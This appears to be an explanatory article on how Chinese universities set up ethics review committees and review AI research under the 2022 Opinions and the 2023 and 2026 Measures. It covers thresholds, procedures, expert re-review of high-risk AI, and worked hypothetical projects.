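# Chinese university ethics review committees for AI research, 2022 to 2025

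## What the 2022 Opinions and the 2023 Measures ask of universities

Research ethics review means examining a planned study to decide whether its risks to people, animals or society are acceptable. The reviewer is usually a committee inside the institution that will run the study. The committee reads the plan before work starts and can approve it, ask for changes or refuse. Until the early 2020s, China's rules on ethics review dealt mainly with medical research and laboratory animals.

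Together, two documents extend ethics review to science and technology in general, including artificial intelligence (AI), and make each university responsible for reviewing its own projects. In March 2022, the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of China's cabinet, the State Council, jointly issued a policy document, the *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (the 2022 Opinions). In 2023, the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies jointly issued the detailed procedure, the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (the 2023 Measures).

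### Why review spread beyond medicine

China had ethics rules for some kinds of research long before 2022. Zhang (2026), in *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology*, lists regulations on experimental animals from 1988, ethical principles for embryonic stem cell research from 2003 and measures for reviewing biomedical research on people from 2016. Xue and Shang (2022), in *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?*, criticize the 2003 principles for lacking operational detail and argue that China's embryo research rules need more binding force.

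The best-known failure came in November 2018, when the biologist He Jiankui announced that he had created the world's first gene-edited babies. Zhang (2020), in *Civil code will strengthen research ethics*, places this event at the start of a run of legal changes. In 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $412,000). His offences included forging ethics approval documents and practising medicine without a licence, according to Jiang (2023) in *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review*. The forgery matters most for universities, because a review system that relies on a committee's letter fails if nobody checks that the committee wrote it. Wu and Kong (2023), in *A study on the normative path of ethics review in China*, see the case as exposing loopholes in the whole system. The 2023 Measures now list obtaining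 approval by fraud or forgery first among violations.

In *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*, a commentary on the 2023 Measures in a Chinese medical ethics journal, 周, 孙 and 周 (2024) give a broader reason than gene editing for extending the new rules to AI. Fraud with AI tools, face-swapping and pricing algorithms that overcharge loyal customers had all caused public anger, while China's review rules still concentrated on medicine. They also write that some existing committees simply stamped grant applications because deadlines left no time for a real review. University committees sat mainly in medical schools, which must have left many computer scientists with no obvious place to apply.

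As a first step, the Chinese Communist Party's central reform commission approved a plan for a national science and technology ethics commission on 24 July 2019. China Daily reported the decision a week later in *National science and technology ethics committee* (2019). A news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society connects the decision to the previous year's gene-editing scandal. In late August, Wang (2019) reported in *Ethics body set to improve oversight of tech* that the details of the plan were still not public. Some accounts date the commission to 2020, which is probably when it started work. The commission, which has a subcommittee for AI, guides and coordinates the national system, while institutions review individual projects.

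The legislature then revised the Law on the Progress of Science and Technology, the basic statute on research, in 2021. *简评《科技伦理审查办法（试行）（征求意见稿）》*, by 顾, 尤 and 郑 (2023) of the law firm Han Kun, notes that the revised law expressly calls for better ethics rules. *企业或需自设伦理委员会*, by 顾, 尤 and colleagues (2023) at the same firm, describes the penalties in Article 112. An institution or a government department can order a researcher who breaches research ethics to put things right. The authorities can also stop the work, recover public money and confiscate illegal gains. In serious cases they can publicise the breach and bar those responsible from publicly funded research for a period.

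### The 2022 Opinions

The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft, *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*, in July 2021. The final version dropped "Guiding" from the title, which translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, regard as a step down in authority. However, the final version was issued by the Party centre and the cabinet rather than one department of a ministry, and their much higher rank probably matters more to a public university.

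Under the 2022 Opinions, universities have the same basic duties as research institutes, hospitals and companies. Each institution must look for ethical risks in its own research and deal with them promptly. It must also set up a science and technology ethics committee as its circumstances require, and give the committee what it needs to work independently. Research on people or laboratory animals needs the committee's approval, and an institution that cannot support a committee must commission another institution's committee to review such research. All other research needs only a risk assessment or a review. Under the 2022 wording, an AI project with no human participants could therefore go ahead with only a risk assessment.

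The Opinions and the Measures group AI with life science and medicine in the plan for field-specific ethics norms, the programme of legislative research for 2021 to 2025, and the duty to form an ethics review committee. Universities are also to make ethics an important part of undergraduate and graduate education in relevant subjects, and to train new research staff in ethics. A university is the first to investigate violations by its own people, but if the university itself or its leaders are suspected, the authority above it investigates.

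None of this is law in the strict sense. The Opinions are a joint policy document, and one of their stated aims is to turn important ethics norms into laws and regulations later. Xue and Shang, in their survey of embryo research rules, say that "normative documents" from the State Council or ministries lack legal effect, and the Opinions seem no stronger in court. Chinese public universities are still under more pressure to comply than this suggests. The notice that accompanied the Opinions required every region and department to carry them out, and Party members who violate research ethics face Party discipline as well as ordinary sanctions.

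In October 2022 the Party group of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (中国科学院), the state's largest research organisation, sent all subordinate units trial opinions on implementing the 2022 Opinions. It also named the offices responsible for carrying them out (中国科学院, 2022).

### How the 2023 Measures came about

The science ministry released a draft of the Measures on 4 April 2023 and took public comments until 3 May, according to China Briefing's *Ethical Review of Science and Technology in China* (2023). The final text is dated 7 September 2023. The ministry published it on 8 October, and it took effect on 1 December.

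Besides the Ministry of Science and Technology, the issuers were:

- the Ministry of Education
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs
- the National Health Commission
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences
- the Chinese Academy of Engineering
- the China Association for Science and Technology
- the Science and Technology Committee of the Central Military Commission

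Under the Measures, each ministry supervises ethics review within its own system, so the Ministry of Education is the most important one for universities.

Xinhua's *China unveils trial guideline on review of sci-tech ethics* (2023) gives the official aim as fixing unclear responsibilities, nonstandard procedures and weak mechanisms. 顾 and colleagues compared the draft Measures with the final text and found no real change in scope, but a looser rule for ministries that want their own arrangements. The draft required a ministry's special rules to be at least as strict as the Measures, while the final text requires only that they conform to the "spirit" of the Measures. This gives ministries more discretion and leaves the boundary between overlapping rules uncertain.

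The Measures have more legal force than a recommendation but less than a statute. They were issued under the science ministry's notice *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023), with an ordinary document number, after the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission had agreed to them. By contrast, the ministry issued its formal rules on administrative penalties, *科学技术部行政处罚实施办法* (2023), as a numbered ministerial order. The Measures therefore appear to be a normative document too, and their treatment of penalties fits that status. Articles 47 and 48 list violations by institutions, researchers and committee members but refer to other laws and regulations for the punishment. As 顾 and colleagues point out, a case would have to rest on statutes such as the science and technology progress law, the Civil Code or the Criminal Law.

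For AI, the biggest addition to the Opinions is Article 2 of the 2023 Measures, which extends review to research that uses personal data, even if the researchers never meet the people concerned. It also covers research that doesn't directly involve people or animals but may pose ethical risks to health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. A recommendation algorithm trained on user records could fall under the personal data clause, and a text generator that might spread false news could fall under public order. Under rules written for clinical trials, neither project would have seemed to need ethics review.

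### Which universities must have a committee

Article 4 of the Measures makes every university responsible for managing the ethics review of its own research. The Measures require a committee only at institutions that work in fields such as life science, medicine and AI and whose research content touches ethically sensitive areas ("研究内容涉及科技伦理敏感领域"). This test comes from the Opinions. The Chinese sentence is identical in 新华网's *中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅印发《关于加强科技伦理治理的意见》* (2022), the text of the Opinions on the Xinhua news agency's website, and *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), the Chinese text of the Measures.

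The Chinese texts of the 2022 Opinions and Article 4 of the 2023 Measures set the same conditions, but CSET's English translations differ. Its translation of the Opinions applies the duty to institutions in those fields "or whose research involves sensitive S&T ethics areas" (S&T is science and technology), while its translation of Article 4 has "and" in place of "or". With "or", any university with an AI laboratory would have needed a committee from March 2022, however harmless its research. Neither Chinese text has an "or", so the duty applies only to institutions that meet both conditions.

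The two documents differ on institutions that don't meet the test. The Opinions told institutions in general to set up committees as their circumstances required. Article 4 of the Measures is softer, saying that other institutions "may" set one up if they need ethics review.

Neither document defines "sensitive", the term that decides who must have a committee, although Article 52 of the Measures defines "ethical risk" and "minimal risks". 顾 and colleagues regretted the gap within a day of publication and hoped for official guidance. They read life science, medicine and AI as themselves the sensitive areas, which would require nearly any research university to have a committee. Jiang, in the state newspaper China Daily, treated sensitivity as a further condition beyond working in one of those fields. The wording favours Jiang's reading, because the second condition would be redundant if all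 AI research were sensitive. Even so, a cautious university has good reason to follow the broader reading, as it cannot know in advance how an inspector would interpret the term.

Some research is clearly sensitive. An appendix to the Measures lists seven kinds of work that need a second review by outside experts, including algorithms able to mobilise public opinion. A university doing such work could hardly argue that it needs no committee. Most of what a computer science department does falls between these cases and clearly non-sensitive work, such as a faster method for sorting images of galaxies, and the text gives little help in deciding which of it is sensitive.

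The gap affects who reviews a project more than whether it is reviewed. A project that falls within Article 2 needs review even if the university has no committee, in which case Article 13 requires the university to commission a qualified outside committee in writing. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* also let universities set up a committee or use an outside one. In March 2026, ten government departments adopted the AI-specific trial rules that came out of this draft (the 2026 AI Measures).

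A university that has a committee must give it staff, office space and money, and must protect its independence. These duties conflict somewhat, because the university funds the committee, benefits from the grants that the committee's approvals make possible, and is the first to investigate when something goes wrong.

### The separate rules for life science and medicine

Many universities already had a firmer duty under the *Measures for Ethical Review of Life Science and Medical Research* (2023). The National Health Commission issued these rules with the Ministry of Education, the science ministry and the National Administration of Traditional Chinese Medicine on 18 February 2023, about six weeks before the draft Measures appeared. They took effect the same day. The rules cover only research involving people, but they define it widely, including studies of psychology and behaviour, trials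 of new technologies on the human body, and the use of health records and other personal information to study medical questions.

Here, Article 5 requires universities that carry out life science or medical research involving people to set up an ethics review committee, with no sensitivity test. The vagueness of Article 4 therefore makes little difference to whether a large university with a medical school has a committee, but it is unclear whether that committee can handle AI projects from the rest of the campus. At an engineering university with no research on people, Article 4 may be the only provision that requires a committee.

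Some AI projects fall under both sets of rules. A system that reads hospital scans uses patients' data to study a medical question, so the February rules apply, and it also uses personal data, so the 2023 Measures apply. Which rules are used can determine whether a project needs review. Wu and Kong, drawing on the February rules, list research on anonymised data among the kinds that can be exempt. The 2023 Measures exempt no work within their scope, and the lightest review they allow is a simplified one by at least two committee members.

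Under Article 54 of the Measures, a ministry's special rules take priority if they are consistent with the spirit of the Measures. 顾 and colleagues therefore expect both sets of rules to apply to medical research on people, with the health authorities' rules probably coming first. Under the February rules, a new committee must be registered in a national medical research system within three months. Under the 2023 Measures, it must be registered on a science ministry platform within 30 days. 周 and colleagues note that when a hospital works with a partner outside medicine, it is unclear whether the project must be registered in both systems or only one.

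## Setting up a committee and reviewing an ordinary AI project

The 2023 Measures from China's Ministry of Science and Technology set out one procedure for all fields. A university forms a committee, researchers assess the risks of their own projects, and the committee reviews any project that falls within Article 2. For AI, the hardest part is probably deciding which projects need review.

### Forming the committee

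A committee needs at least seven members, including a chair and some deputy chairs. It must include both men and women, scientists from relevant fields, experts in subjects such as ethics and law, and people from outside the university. Members serve terms of up to five years and can serve again.

One person can meet several of these requirements, and the rules set no minimum number of outsiders, so a committee of six employees and one outside lawyer could be valid. It is also unclear whether any member must know about AI, because the scientists need only a "relevant" background. The 2026 AI Measures resolve this by requiring experts in AI technology and its applications, according to the English translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

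The 2023 Measures do not specify who chooses the committee's members or chair. Under the National Health Commission's February 2023 rules for medical research, by contrast, committee members choose their chair, whom the institution then appoints. The Measures would allow a university to appoint its own vice-president for research to the committee, although that person's job is partly to win grants. Members must step aside when they have a conflict of interest, but this rule is better suited to a stake in one project than to a general interest in getting projects approved.

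The committee must write a charter and rules on review, supervision, confidentiality, record-keeping and conflicts of interest. It also advises and trains researchers, handles complaints, and decides whether a project needs expert re-review (a second review by outside experts).

The university has 30 calendar days to register the committee on the science ministry's national platform, and the entry must include the committee's membership, charter and working rules. According to the platform's user manual, *国家科技伦理管理信息登记平台建设项目用户操作手册* (Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, 2023), someone from the committee enters the details, and a university administrator checks them and sends them to the science ministry. The Measures don't require a new committee to wait for approval before it starts reviewing. The manual describes logins for government authorities, institutions, committees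 and researchers but no public view, so outsiders probably can't check whether a university has registered.

### Deciding whether an AI project needs review

Under Article 9, every research project needs an ethical risk assessment. The committee writes the assessment method and guides researchers in using it. If the assessment shows that the project falls within Article 2, the project leader must apply for review. In practice, the leader is likely to make this first decision and has the most to lose from a delay, yet the Measures don't require anyone to check a conclusion that no review is needed. Good methods are also scarce. 周 and colleagues write that risk is hard to quantify, and the examples they suggest following all come from medicine, such as a 2023 guideline on the benefits and risks of new drugs.

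Article 2 has four categories, and AI research can fall into any of them:

- Research with human participants, including tests, surveys, observation and the use of personal data. Training a face recognition system on identifiable photographs belongs here.
- Research with laboratory animals, such as building a model that decodes brain recordings from live mice.
- Research that may pose ethical risks to health, the environment, public order or sustainable development, such as work on a text generator that might spread false news.
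- Research that needs review under other laws or state rules. According to Zhong Lun's *Redefining Ethical Boundaries for AI-powered Research*, a law firm's commentary, these include the rules on recommendation algorithms and on deep synthesis (AI-generated or altered media). Both sets of rules address providers of online services, so they probably matter to a university mainly when a laboratory puts a system online.

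Some AI work plainly falls outside all four, such as proving that a training algorithm converges.

Training a language model on public text is much less clear. Web pages contain names, opinions and life stories, so a literal reading of "personal information" covers almost any large collection of text. But Article 2 mentions personal data as part of research with human participants, and someone whose old forum post ends up in a training set is hardly a participant in the ordinary sense. The February medical rules allow an exemption for lawfully obtained public data if the research harms nobody and involves no sensitive personal information or commercial interests. Article 54 of the 2023 Measures fills gaps with "other existing rules", but it seems a stretch to apply a medical research exemption to a chatbot.

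Data protection law doesn't settle the matter either. In *机器学习中已公开个人数据的合法利用路径*, Wang Wanqing (王婉清, 2026) describes public personal data as an important source of training text, but finds that the limits on scraping it are unclear. The science ministry seems to favour a broad approach, at least in medicine. Its 2026 guidelines on AI medical imaging, *人工智能医学影像研究伦理指引*, cover basic algorithm research and include large non-medical datasets for pre-training in their definition of relevant data. A cautious laboratory would apply for review, especially because a model that writes convincing falsehoods may pose a risk to public order whatever data it was trained on.

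In *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构*, the legal scholar Zhao Jingwu (赵精武, 2025) argues that the vagueness arises because nobody has made clear what AI ethics review is for, which leaves its scope, standards and procedure uncertain.

Chongqing, a municipality in south-west China, has a much simpler test. On 23 December 2024 the Chongqing Science and Technology Bureau issued *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引*, guidelines on ethics review that took effect on 1 February 2025. They repeat most of the Measures but add AI as a category of its own, covering its management, research and development, supply and use. This category has no risk threshold, so training a model on public text needs review. Read literally, the guidelines also require review for buying a chatbot subscription, because the definition extends to purchasing and consumption. The bureau presumably didn't intend this and may have taken the wording from China's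 national AI ethics norms, which it cites as one basis for the guidelines. Because the guidelines offer only "general guidance", a university could probably defend a narrower reading.

Other cases are easy to classify but still raise problems later in the process. In one hypothetical case, a laboratory wants to test a language-model tutor (a chatbot that helps with coursework) on 200 students for one term and keep the chat logs. This project clearly needs review because the students are human participants and the logs contain personal data.

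### The application and the choice of procedure

The leader of the tutor project must send the committee:

- an overview of the project, including its purpose, why it is necessary and any earlier ethics reviews
- the research plan, with the ethical risks, the measures to control them, an emergency plan and the form in which the results will appear
- the institutions' legal credentials, the researchers' experience and ethics training, the sources of funding and any conflicts of interest
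- consent forms and an explanation of where the data come from
- a written promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity
- anything else the committee considers necessary

For the tutor, the consent form probably matters most. Students should know who will read their chats, how long the laboratory will keep them and whether it will use them to train other models. An application can include every required document and still give reviewers little information. For example, the application guide from the University of Science and Technology of China's Suzhou institute (2026), *项目申请阶段伦理审查受理范围与操作步骤*, has tick-boxes for the type of algorithm and data and allows at most 300 characters on risks and how to control them.

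The committee then decides whether to accept the application and which procedure to use. If documents are missing, it must list them all at once. It generally has 30 days from acceptance to reach a decision, but there is no deadline for acceptance. It can extend the 30-day period in special circumstances if it states the new limit.

The laboratory can't start in the meantime. The guidelines on responsible research (*负责任研究行为规范指引*) from the science ministry's supervision department (2023) require researchers to get approval first and then stay within the approved plan. The Measures list a breach of either requirement as a violation.

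A full meeting is the default. Simplified review, by at least two members whom the chair selects, is available in three situations:

- The project poses no more than minimal risk.
- The researchers want a minor change to an approved plan, and the change doesn't affect the balance of risks and benefits.
- The committee is following up a project that has not changed much.

The Measures define minimal risk as the routine risk of daily life or of a health check-up. The comparison with a check-up helps in judging the risk of a blood test, but not the risk of a leak of chat logs. The 2026 AI Measures keep only the comparison with daily life.

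The tutor could qualify for simplified review if the students are adult volunteers who use it for ungraded practice and can withdraw freely, and if the laboratory removes names before anyone reads the logs. The risks would then be close to those of an ordinary study app. Simplified review would be hard to justify if the tutor marked coursework or encouraged students to discuss personal problems.

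A case must go to a full meeting if the reviewers reach a negative conclusion, have doubts about the content or disagree, or if a member asks for a meeting. Suppose one reviewer doubts that the laboratory has a plan in case students tell the tutor about depression. The two reviewers can then no longer approve the project by themselves. Reviewers can never reject a project by themselves, so the simplified procedure can only end in some form of approval or a full meeting.

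This protects applicants better than it protects students. A chair who wants a project to pass can choose two sympathetic reviewers, and the other members may never hear of it. Under the February medical rules, the result of a simplified review must go before a committee meeting. The 2023 Measures require only that the decision include the reasons for using the simplified procedure.

### The full meeting

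At least five members must attend, including members "from the different categories" in Article 7. This could mean every category or just more than one. The committee can question the applicant and invite outside advisers, who have no vote.

A decision needs the support of at least two-thirds of the members present. If five members attend, the tutor needs four votes, even on a committee of 15. The February medical rules require more than half of all members, which would mean eight votes on that committee. 周 and colleagues explain the looser rule as a way to make review workable outside medicine, especially for new committees and small institutions. This seems reasonable, but the rule also applies to large universities, which have less need of it.

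Article 15 contains the standards for the decision. The project must have scientific and social value, and its risks must be reasonable relative to its benefits. Recruitment must be fair, consent forms must be clear, and vulnerable people need special protection. If the tutor's developers also teach the 200 students, the committee should ask whether the students feel free to refuse.

Article 15(5) adds requirements for data and algorithms. Data handling must comply with national rules on data security and personal information, and the laboratory needs suitable plans for monitoring risks and responding to emergencies. Algorithms, models and systems must be designed, implemented and applied according to principles such as fairness, transparency, reliability and controllability. Users' rights need comprehensive protection. The Chinese text of the Measures also requires algorithms, models and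 systems to meet "relevant national requirements" (符合国家有关要求), a phrase that CSET's English translation omits. This requirement gives committees a reason to check AI regulations outside the Measures.

For the tutor, the committee could ask where the laboratory will store the logs, whether weaker students get worse help, how often the tutor teaches something false and whether a teacher can switch it off. But Article 15(5) sets no thresholds. One committee could accept a tutor that gets 5% of its answers wrong while another rejects it, and both could cite the principle of reliability. Transparency is harder to judge because the developers of a large language model can't fully explain its answers, so each committee has to decide how much explanation is enough. The 2026 AI Measures are more specific, with questions about the selection of training data, users' ability to intervene and the keeping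 of system logs, but they also set no numerical thresholds.

The committee can approve the project, approve it with modifications, ask to review it again after modifications, or reject it. It must specify any changes it wants and give reasons for a rejection. If three of five members want to approve the tutor and two want to see a revised plan first, neither option has the required two-thirds, and the Measures have no rule for breaking the deadlock. Approval with modifications is risky because no article requires the committee to check the changes before work begins.

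The Chongqing guidelines list the same four decisions, but the attached ballot paper has only three, omitting a second review after modifications. A member who wants to see a corrected consent form would have to write this under "other opinions". The 2026 AI Measures keep the second review but drop approval with modifications. Geopolitechs' translation misleadingly has "approval after modification" where the Chinese means a new review after modification.

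### Appeals, follow-up and annual reports

If the committee rejects the tutor, the laboratory can appeal in writing, but only to the same committee, which has to make a new decision only if it thinks the grounds are sufficient. The Measures set no deadline for this and provide no appeal to a higher body. Under the 2026 AI Measures, applicants have three working days to appeal and the committee has seven to make any new decision, but the appeal still goes to the same committee. Students who object to an approval can't appeal, although anyone can complain to the university or the authorities about a breach of research ethics.

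After approval, the committee must carry out a follow-up review, generally within 12 months. It checks whether the researchers are following the plan, whether the safeguards are in place and whether the risks have changed. It can suspend or stop the project. A one-term trial of the tutor could end before the first follow-up.

Until then, the committee depends on the project leader to report anything that may change the risks. This is a particular weakness for AI projects, because the company that supplies the language model may replace it during the term. The students would then be using a different tutor from the one the committee approved. Article 20 covers changes in the "external environment", so the leader should report the replacement if it may affect the risks. However, the leader may not notice it. Planned changes are easier to handle. Two more weeks of testing would probably count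 as a minor change and qualify for simplified review. Training a new model on the logs would go beyond the approved plan and probably beyond what the students agreed to, so the laboratory should apply again.

By 31 March each year, the university must submit a report on the committee's work in the previous year through the national platform. It must register an individual project there only if the project requires expert re-review. An ordinary project like the tutor may therefore leave no separate record outside the university, and the Measures don't specify what the annual report must contain. Chongqing's annual form is more detailed, with spaces for the number of full reviews, simplified reviews, appeals, follow-ups and commissioned reviews. It has no space for the number of rejections, which would be the simplest evidence that a committee is willing to refuse projects.

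### Reviews that involve another institution

A university must commission another institution's committee if it has none of its own or if its own committee isn't capable of the review. The university judges this itself, so a medical committee that doesn't understand language models might still review the tutor. The university also chooses the outside committee and could look for a lenient one. The February medical rules require a commissioned committee to carry out follow-up reviews as well, but the 2023 Measures don't make clear who is responsible for follow-up. Chongqing's guidelines weaken the duty to commission a review, because institutions there "may" do so "as needed".

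Article 13 also lets people who don't belong to an institution commission a review, although CSET's translation obscures this. 周 and colleagues welcome the change because such people previously had to attach themselves to an institution to do research, but they note that quality control and follow-up still need to be worked out.

When several institutions work together, the lead institution can arrange for them to recognise each other's reviews. If three Chinese universities tested the tutor, one committee's approval could serve for all of them. This would save time, but any mistake by that committee would affect all three universities. The rule is stricter for international projects. If a foreign university joined the trial, the project would have to pass both countries' required reviews before it could start.

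## Expert re-review of high-risk AI research

Under Article 25 of the 2023 Measures, the science ministry keeps a list of emerging research that may pose considerable ethical risks. If a project is on the list, the university committee's approval counts only as a preliminary review, and the university must then ask a government authority to convene a panel of outside experts. 周 and colleagues describe this second step, expert re-review, as a new model for riskier research.

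In the Chinese text of the Measures, the re-review list has seven items:

1. Synthesis of new species with a major impact on human life and health, values or the environment.
2. Research that puts human stem cells into animal embryos or fetuses and grows them into individual animals in the womb.
3. Basic research that changes the nuclear genetic material or heredity of human germ cells, fertilised eggs or embryos before implantation.
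4. Clinical studies of invasive brain-computer interfaces (implants that link the brain to a computer) for treating neurological or mental illness.
5. Development of human-machine fusion systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health.
6. Development of models, applications and systems able to mobilise public opinion and guide social consciousness.
7. Development of highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or personal health.

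Items 5 to 7 concern AI directly. All three cover only research and development (研发), so they apply to building a system but apparently not to studying an existing one. For example, a psychologist who tests whether a commercial chatbot shifts students' political views needs ordinary review but probably not re-review.

The Measures don't define any of the key terms in these items, and nobody outside the university has to confirm a committee's decision that a project isn't on the list. A committee that wants to spare its colleagues a long wait can therefore read the list narrowly. Doing so is risky because running a listed project without re-review is a violation under Article 47, and neglect of duty by committee members is a violation under Article 48.

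### Human-machine fusion and brain implants

"Fusion" (融合) suggests that a person and a device work as one unit. A motorised leg brace that reads a stroke patient's muscle signals and moves the leg fits this description well, and it strongly affects the patient's health. A headset that only records students' attention for a study probably doesn't qualify, because it has little effect on them. It might qualify if it also stimulated the brain whenever attention dropped.

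Companion chatbots are harder to classify. They can strongly affect emotions, and Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) names emotional dependence among the increasingly prominent risks of AI. But someone who types messages to a chatbot isn't fused with it in any ordinary sense. A committee could reasonably leave most chatbots out of expert re-review and still refer a project that aims to build a long emotional bond with lonely users.

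The item on brain-computer interfaces is a borderline fourth AI category, because these devices often use AI to turn brain signals into words or movements. It covers only clinical studies of implants that treat illness, so a trial of an implant for severe depression clearly needs re-review. The item excludes training a decoder on old recordings, because that isn't a clinical study. It also excludes an implant that lets healthy people steer drones, because that doesn't treat illness, though the implant would probably still count as a human-machine fusion system.

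### Does a general language model count?

The item on public opinion matters most to computer science departments because, read literally, it could cover much of their work on language.

CSET's translation refers to systems that can "mobilize public opinion or channel social awareness". The Chinese joins the two abilities with 和 ("and"), so on a strict reading a system must have both to need re-review. However, the item on fusion systems also uses 和 to join behaviour, emotions and health, and it would be odd to exempt a system that strongly affects emotions because it does not affect health. A committee should probably require re-review if a system has either ability.

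The wording also covers systems according to what they can do, whatever their developers intend. Any capable chat model can write persuasive posts in large numbers and in many styles, so a general language model seems to qualify even if the laboratory built it to answer chemistry questions.

There are two good arguments against reading the item as covering every language model. First, Article 25 reserves the list for research that may pose considerable risks, and this reading would send routine student projects to a ministry panel. Second, a model can't mobilise anyone without an audience, which a model on a laboratory server doesn't have.

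Beijing's draft rules on ethics governance, *关于加强科技伦理治理的实施办法（征求意见稿）* (2024), somewhat support the narrower reading. One sentence sets out plans for ethics review standards for "general large models", and another calls for stronger review and re-review of models that can mobilise public opinion. The drafters seem to have thought of these as different groups, although they could overlap.

The planned release is probably the most useful test of whether a project needs re-review. Adapting a small model to summarise court judgments for an internal experiment shouldn't need it. Training a general chat model for public use probably should, and so should publishing a capable model's weights (the numbers needed to run it), because the laboratory then has no control over the audience. A news recommender on trial with live users clearly needs re-review, as does a model that writes tailored messages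 to raise vaccination rates, however good the cause. A rumour detector is probably outside the item if it only labels posts for researchers, but probably inside if it decides which posts a platform hides.

### Autonomous decision systems

A self-driving campus shuttle and a system that adjusts a patient's anaesthetic without waiting for a doctor both clearly need re-review. Ordinary review should be enough for a program that marks possible tumours for a radiologist, who checks them and makes the decision. Hospital triage software is a less clear case if nurses may overrule it but rarely have time to. The Measures give no scale for measuring autonomy, and a committee would do better to ask how often people actually step in than to rely on a statement that a human makes the final decision.

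The item covers systems intended for (面向) risky settings, so it can apply to research that endangers nobody while it is under way, such as work on a driving model that is meant for roads but run only in a simulator. It would be sensible to let the simulator work go ahead and require re-review before a road test, but the text does not provide for this.

The Chinese word translated as "safety" (安全) also means "security", so this item could cover an AI agent that patches a hospital's computer network without human approval.

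### Which authority organises the re-review

Article 26 sends the application to the "local or relevant industry" authority, meaning a provincial department or a State Council ministry. A university run by the Ministry of Education could fall under either. Article 40 divides supervision by powers and affiliation, which suggests the ministry is the right authority, but at least one such university was unsure. China University of Mining and Technology, in Jiangsu province, adopted rules in December 2023 that send listed projects to "Jiangsu province or the Ministry of Education" (*中国矿业大学科技伦理审查工作办法*, 2023).

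Under Article 22 of the 2026 AI Measures, universities directly under central Party and state bodies apply to the relevant central department for expert re-review, and all others apply to their province. An explainer in 中国电子报, an electronics industry newspaper, describes the same division. Article 22 doesn't name the Ministry of Education, but Article 29 makes each department responsible for its own system. Tsinghua and Peking University should therefore apply to the Ministry of Education, and a university run by the Beijing city government should apply to the city. The vaguer 2023 wording still governs brain implants, which aren't on the AI-specific list.

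Beijing's draft would fill in some of the practical details for universities that apply to the city. It makes two bodies responsible for AI, the city's science and technology commission (which shares its role with the administration of the Zhongguancun technology district) and its economy and information technology bureau. Industry authorities would keep a pool of experts from which to form panels. Regional ethics committees for AI would review projects for institutions that can't do so themselves, and would help with re-review. The draft doesn't bar a regional committee from helping to re-review a project it has already reviewed, although the 2023 Measures exclude its members from the panel.

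The draft would affect Tsinghua and Peking University less. Special rules for central institutions in Beijing take priority over it if they fit its spirit, and under the 2026 AI Measures these universities now go to a central department anyway.

### From preliminary review to final decision

The committee first reviews the project much as it would any other. No article expressly rules out simplified review, but a project listed for its considerable risks could hardly count as minimal risk. If the project passes, the university sends the authority the full application and the committee's opinion. When several institutions take part, the lead institution applies for all of them.

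The authority then forms a panel. In CSET's translation, the panel must include "no fewer than five peer experts" as well as experts in ethics and law, or about seven people in total. In the Chinese text, the minimum comes at the end of the sentence and covers the whole panel, so three computer scientists, an ethicist and a lawyer would be enough. Members of the university's committee can't join a panel on a project that their committee reviewed. The Measures don't expressly exclude other staff of the same university, but panel members must declare direct interests and follow recusal rules.

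Under Article 29, the panel mainly examines whether the committee's opinion complies with the law and ethical requirements, and whether it assesses the risks and safeguards fully and reasonably. A reasonable opinion must also take account of the needs of technological development and the actual state of Chinese science. This could encourage a panel to accept more risk in a field that the government wants to advance, such as AI. The panel can also examine anything else it considers necessary, including the details of the project itself.

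The panel can only agree or disagree, and either opinion needs the support of two-thirds of all its members. On a panel of five this means four votes, even if one expert is absent. As in a university committee, a three-to-two split leads to a deadlock that the Measures don't resolve. The panel can't approve a project on condition that the laboratory adds a safeguard. It presumably has to object, or get the university to change the plan before the vote.

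The authority should generally reply within 30 days of receiving the application. The committee then makes the final decision "according to" the panel's opinion. A negative opinion is in effect a veto, because a laboratory that starts the research without passing re-review commits a violation. The laboratory can appeal against the committee's decision, but the Measures provide no appeal against the panel's opinion.

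Suppose a laboratory wants to build the model that writes tailored vaccination messages. The dates below are invented, on the assumption that the usual 30-day limit on committee decisions applies to the preliminary review.

| Step | Limit in the Measures | Public-opinion model | Ordinary project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee accepts the application | None | 1 March | 1 March |
| Committee decides | 30 days | 31 March (preliminary) | 31 March (final, work can start) |
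| University applies for re-review | None | 7 April | Not needed |
| Authority sends the panel's opinion | 30 days | 7 May | Not needed |
| Committee makes the final decision | None | 14 May (work can start) | Not needed |
| University registers the project | 30 days after approval | By 13 June | Not needed |
| Committee completes its first follow-up review | 6 months (12 for ordinary projects) | By 14 November | By 31 March next year |

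The laboratory waits 74 days instead of 30. The wait could be longer, because two of the steps have no deadline and the authority's 30-day limit is only a general rule. The Measures do not treat a late reply as approval.

Registration gives the government a record of each listed project. According to the national platform's user manual, a researcher enters the plan, the committee adds the results of both reviews, and a university administrator then does the usual check. The university must also report each year on how its listed projects are going. Registration and reporting both happen after approval, so they can't stop a badly reviewed project from starting.

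A project must go through both reviews again if its ethical risk changes in a major way. This could be a heavy burden in AI, where a laboratory may replace the underlying model several times a year. If the vaccination project switched to a much more persuasive model, the researchers could have to wait another two months or more, which would give them a strong incentive to describe the change as minor.

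Emergency review, including re-review, should generally take no more than 72 hours. This limit might apply, for example, to a proposed system for allocating intensive care beds during an epidemic. The committee must include someone from the relevant field or invite an outside adviser, and Article 39 forbids it to lower its standards. The 2026 AI Measures allow 36 hours for the steps before re-review, which would leave the panel 36 hours if the 72-hour total still applies. An authority without a ready pool of experts would struggle to assemble five people in that time.

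### When other state controls replace re-review

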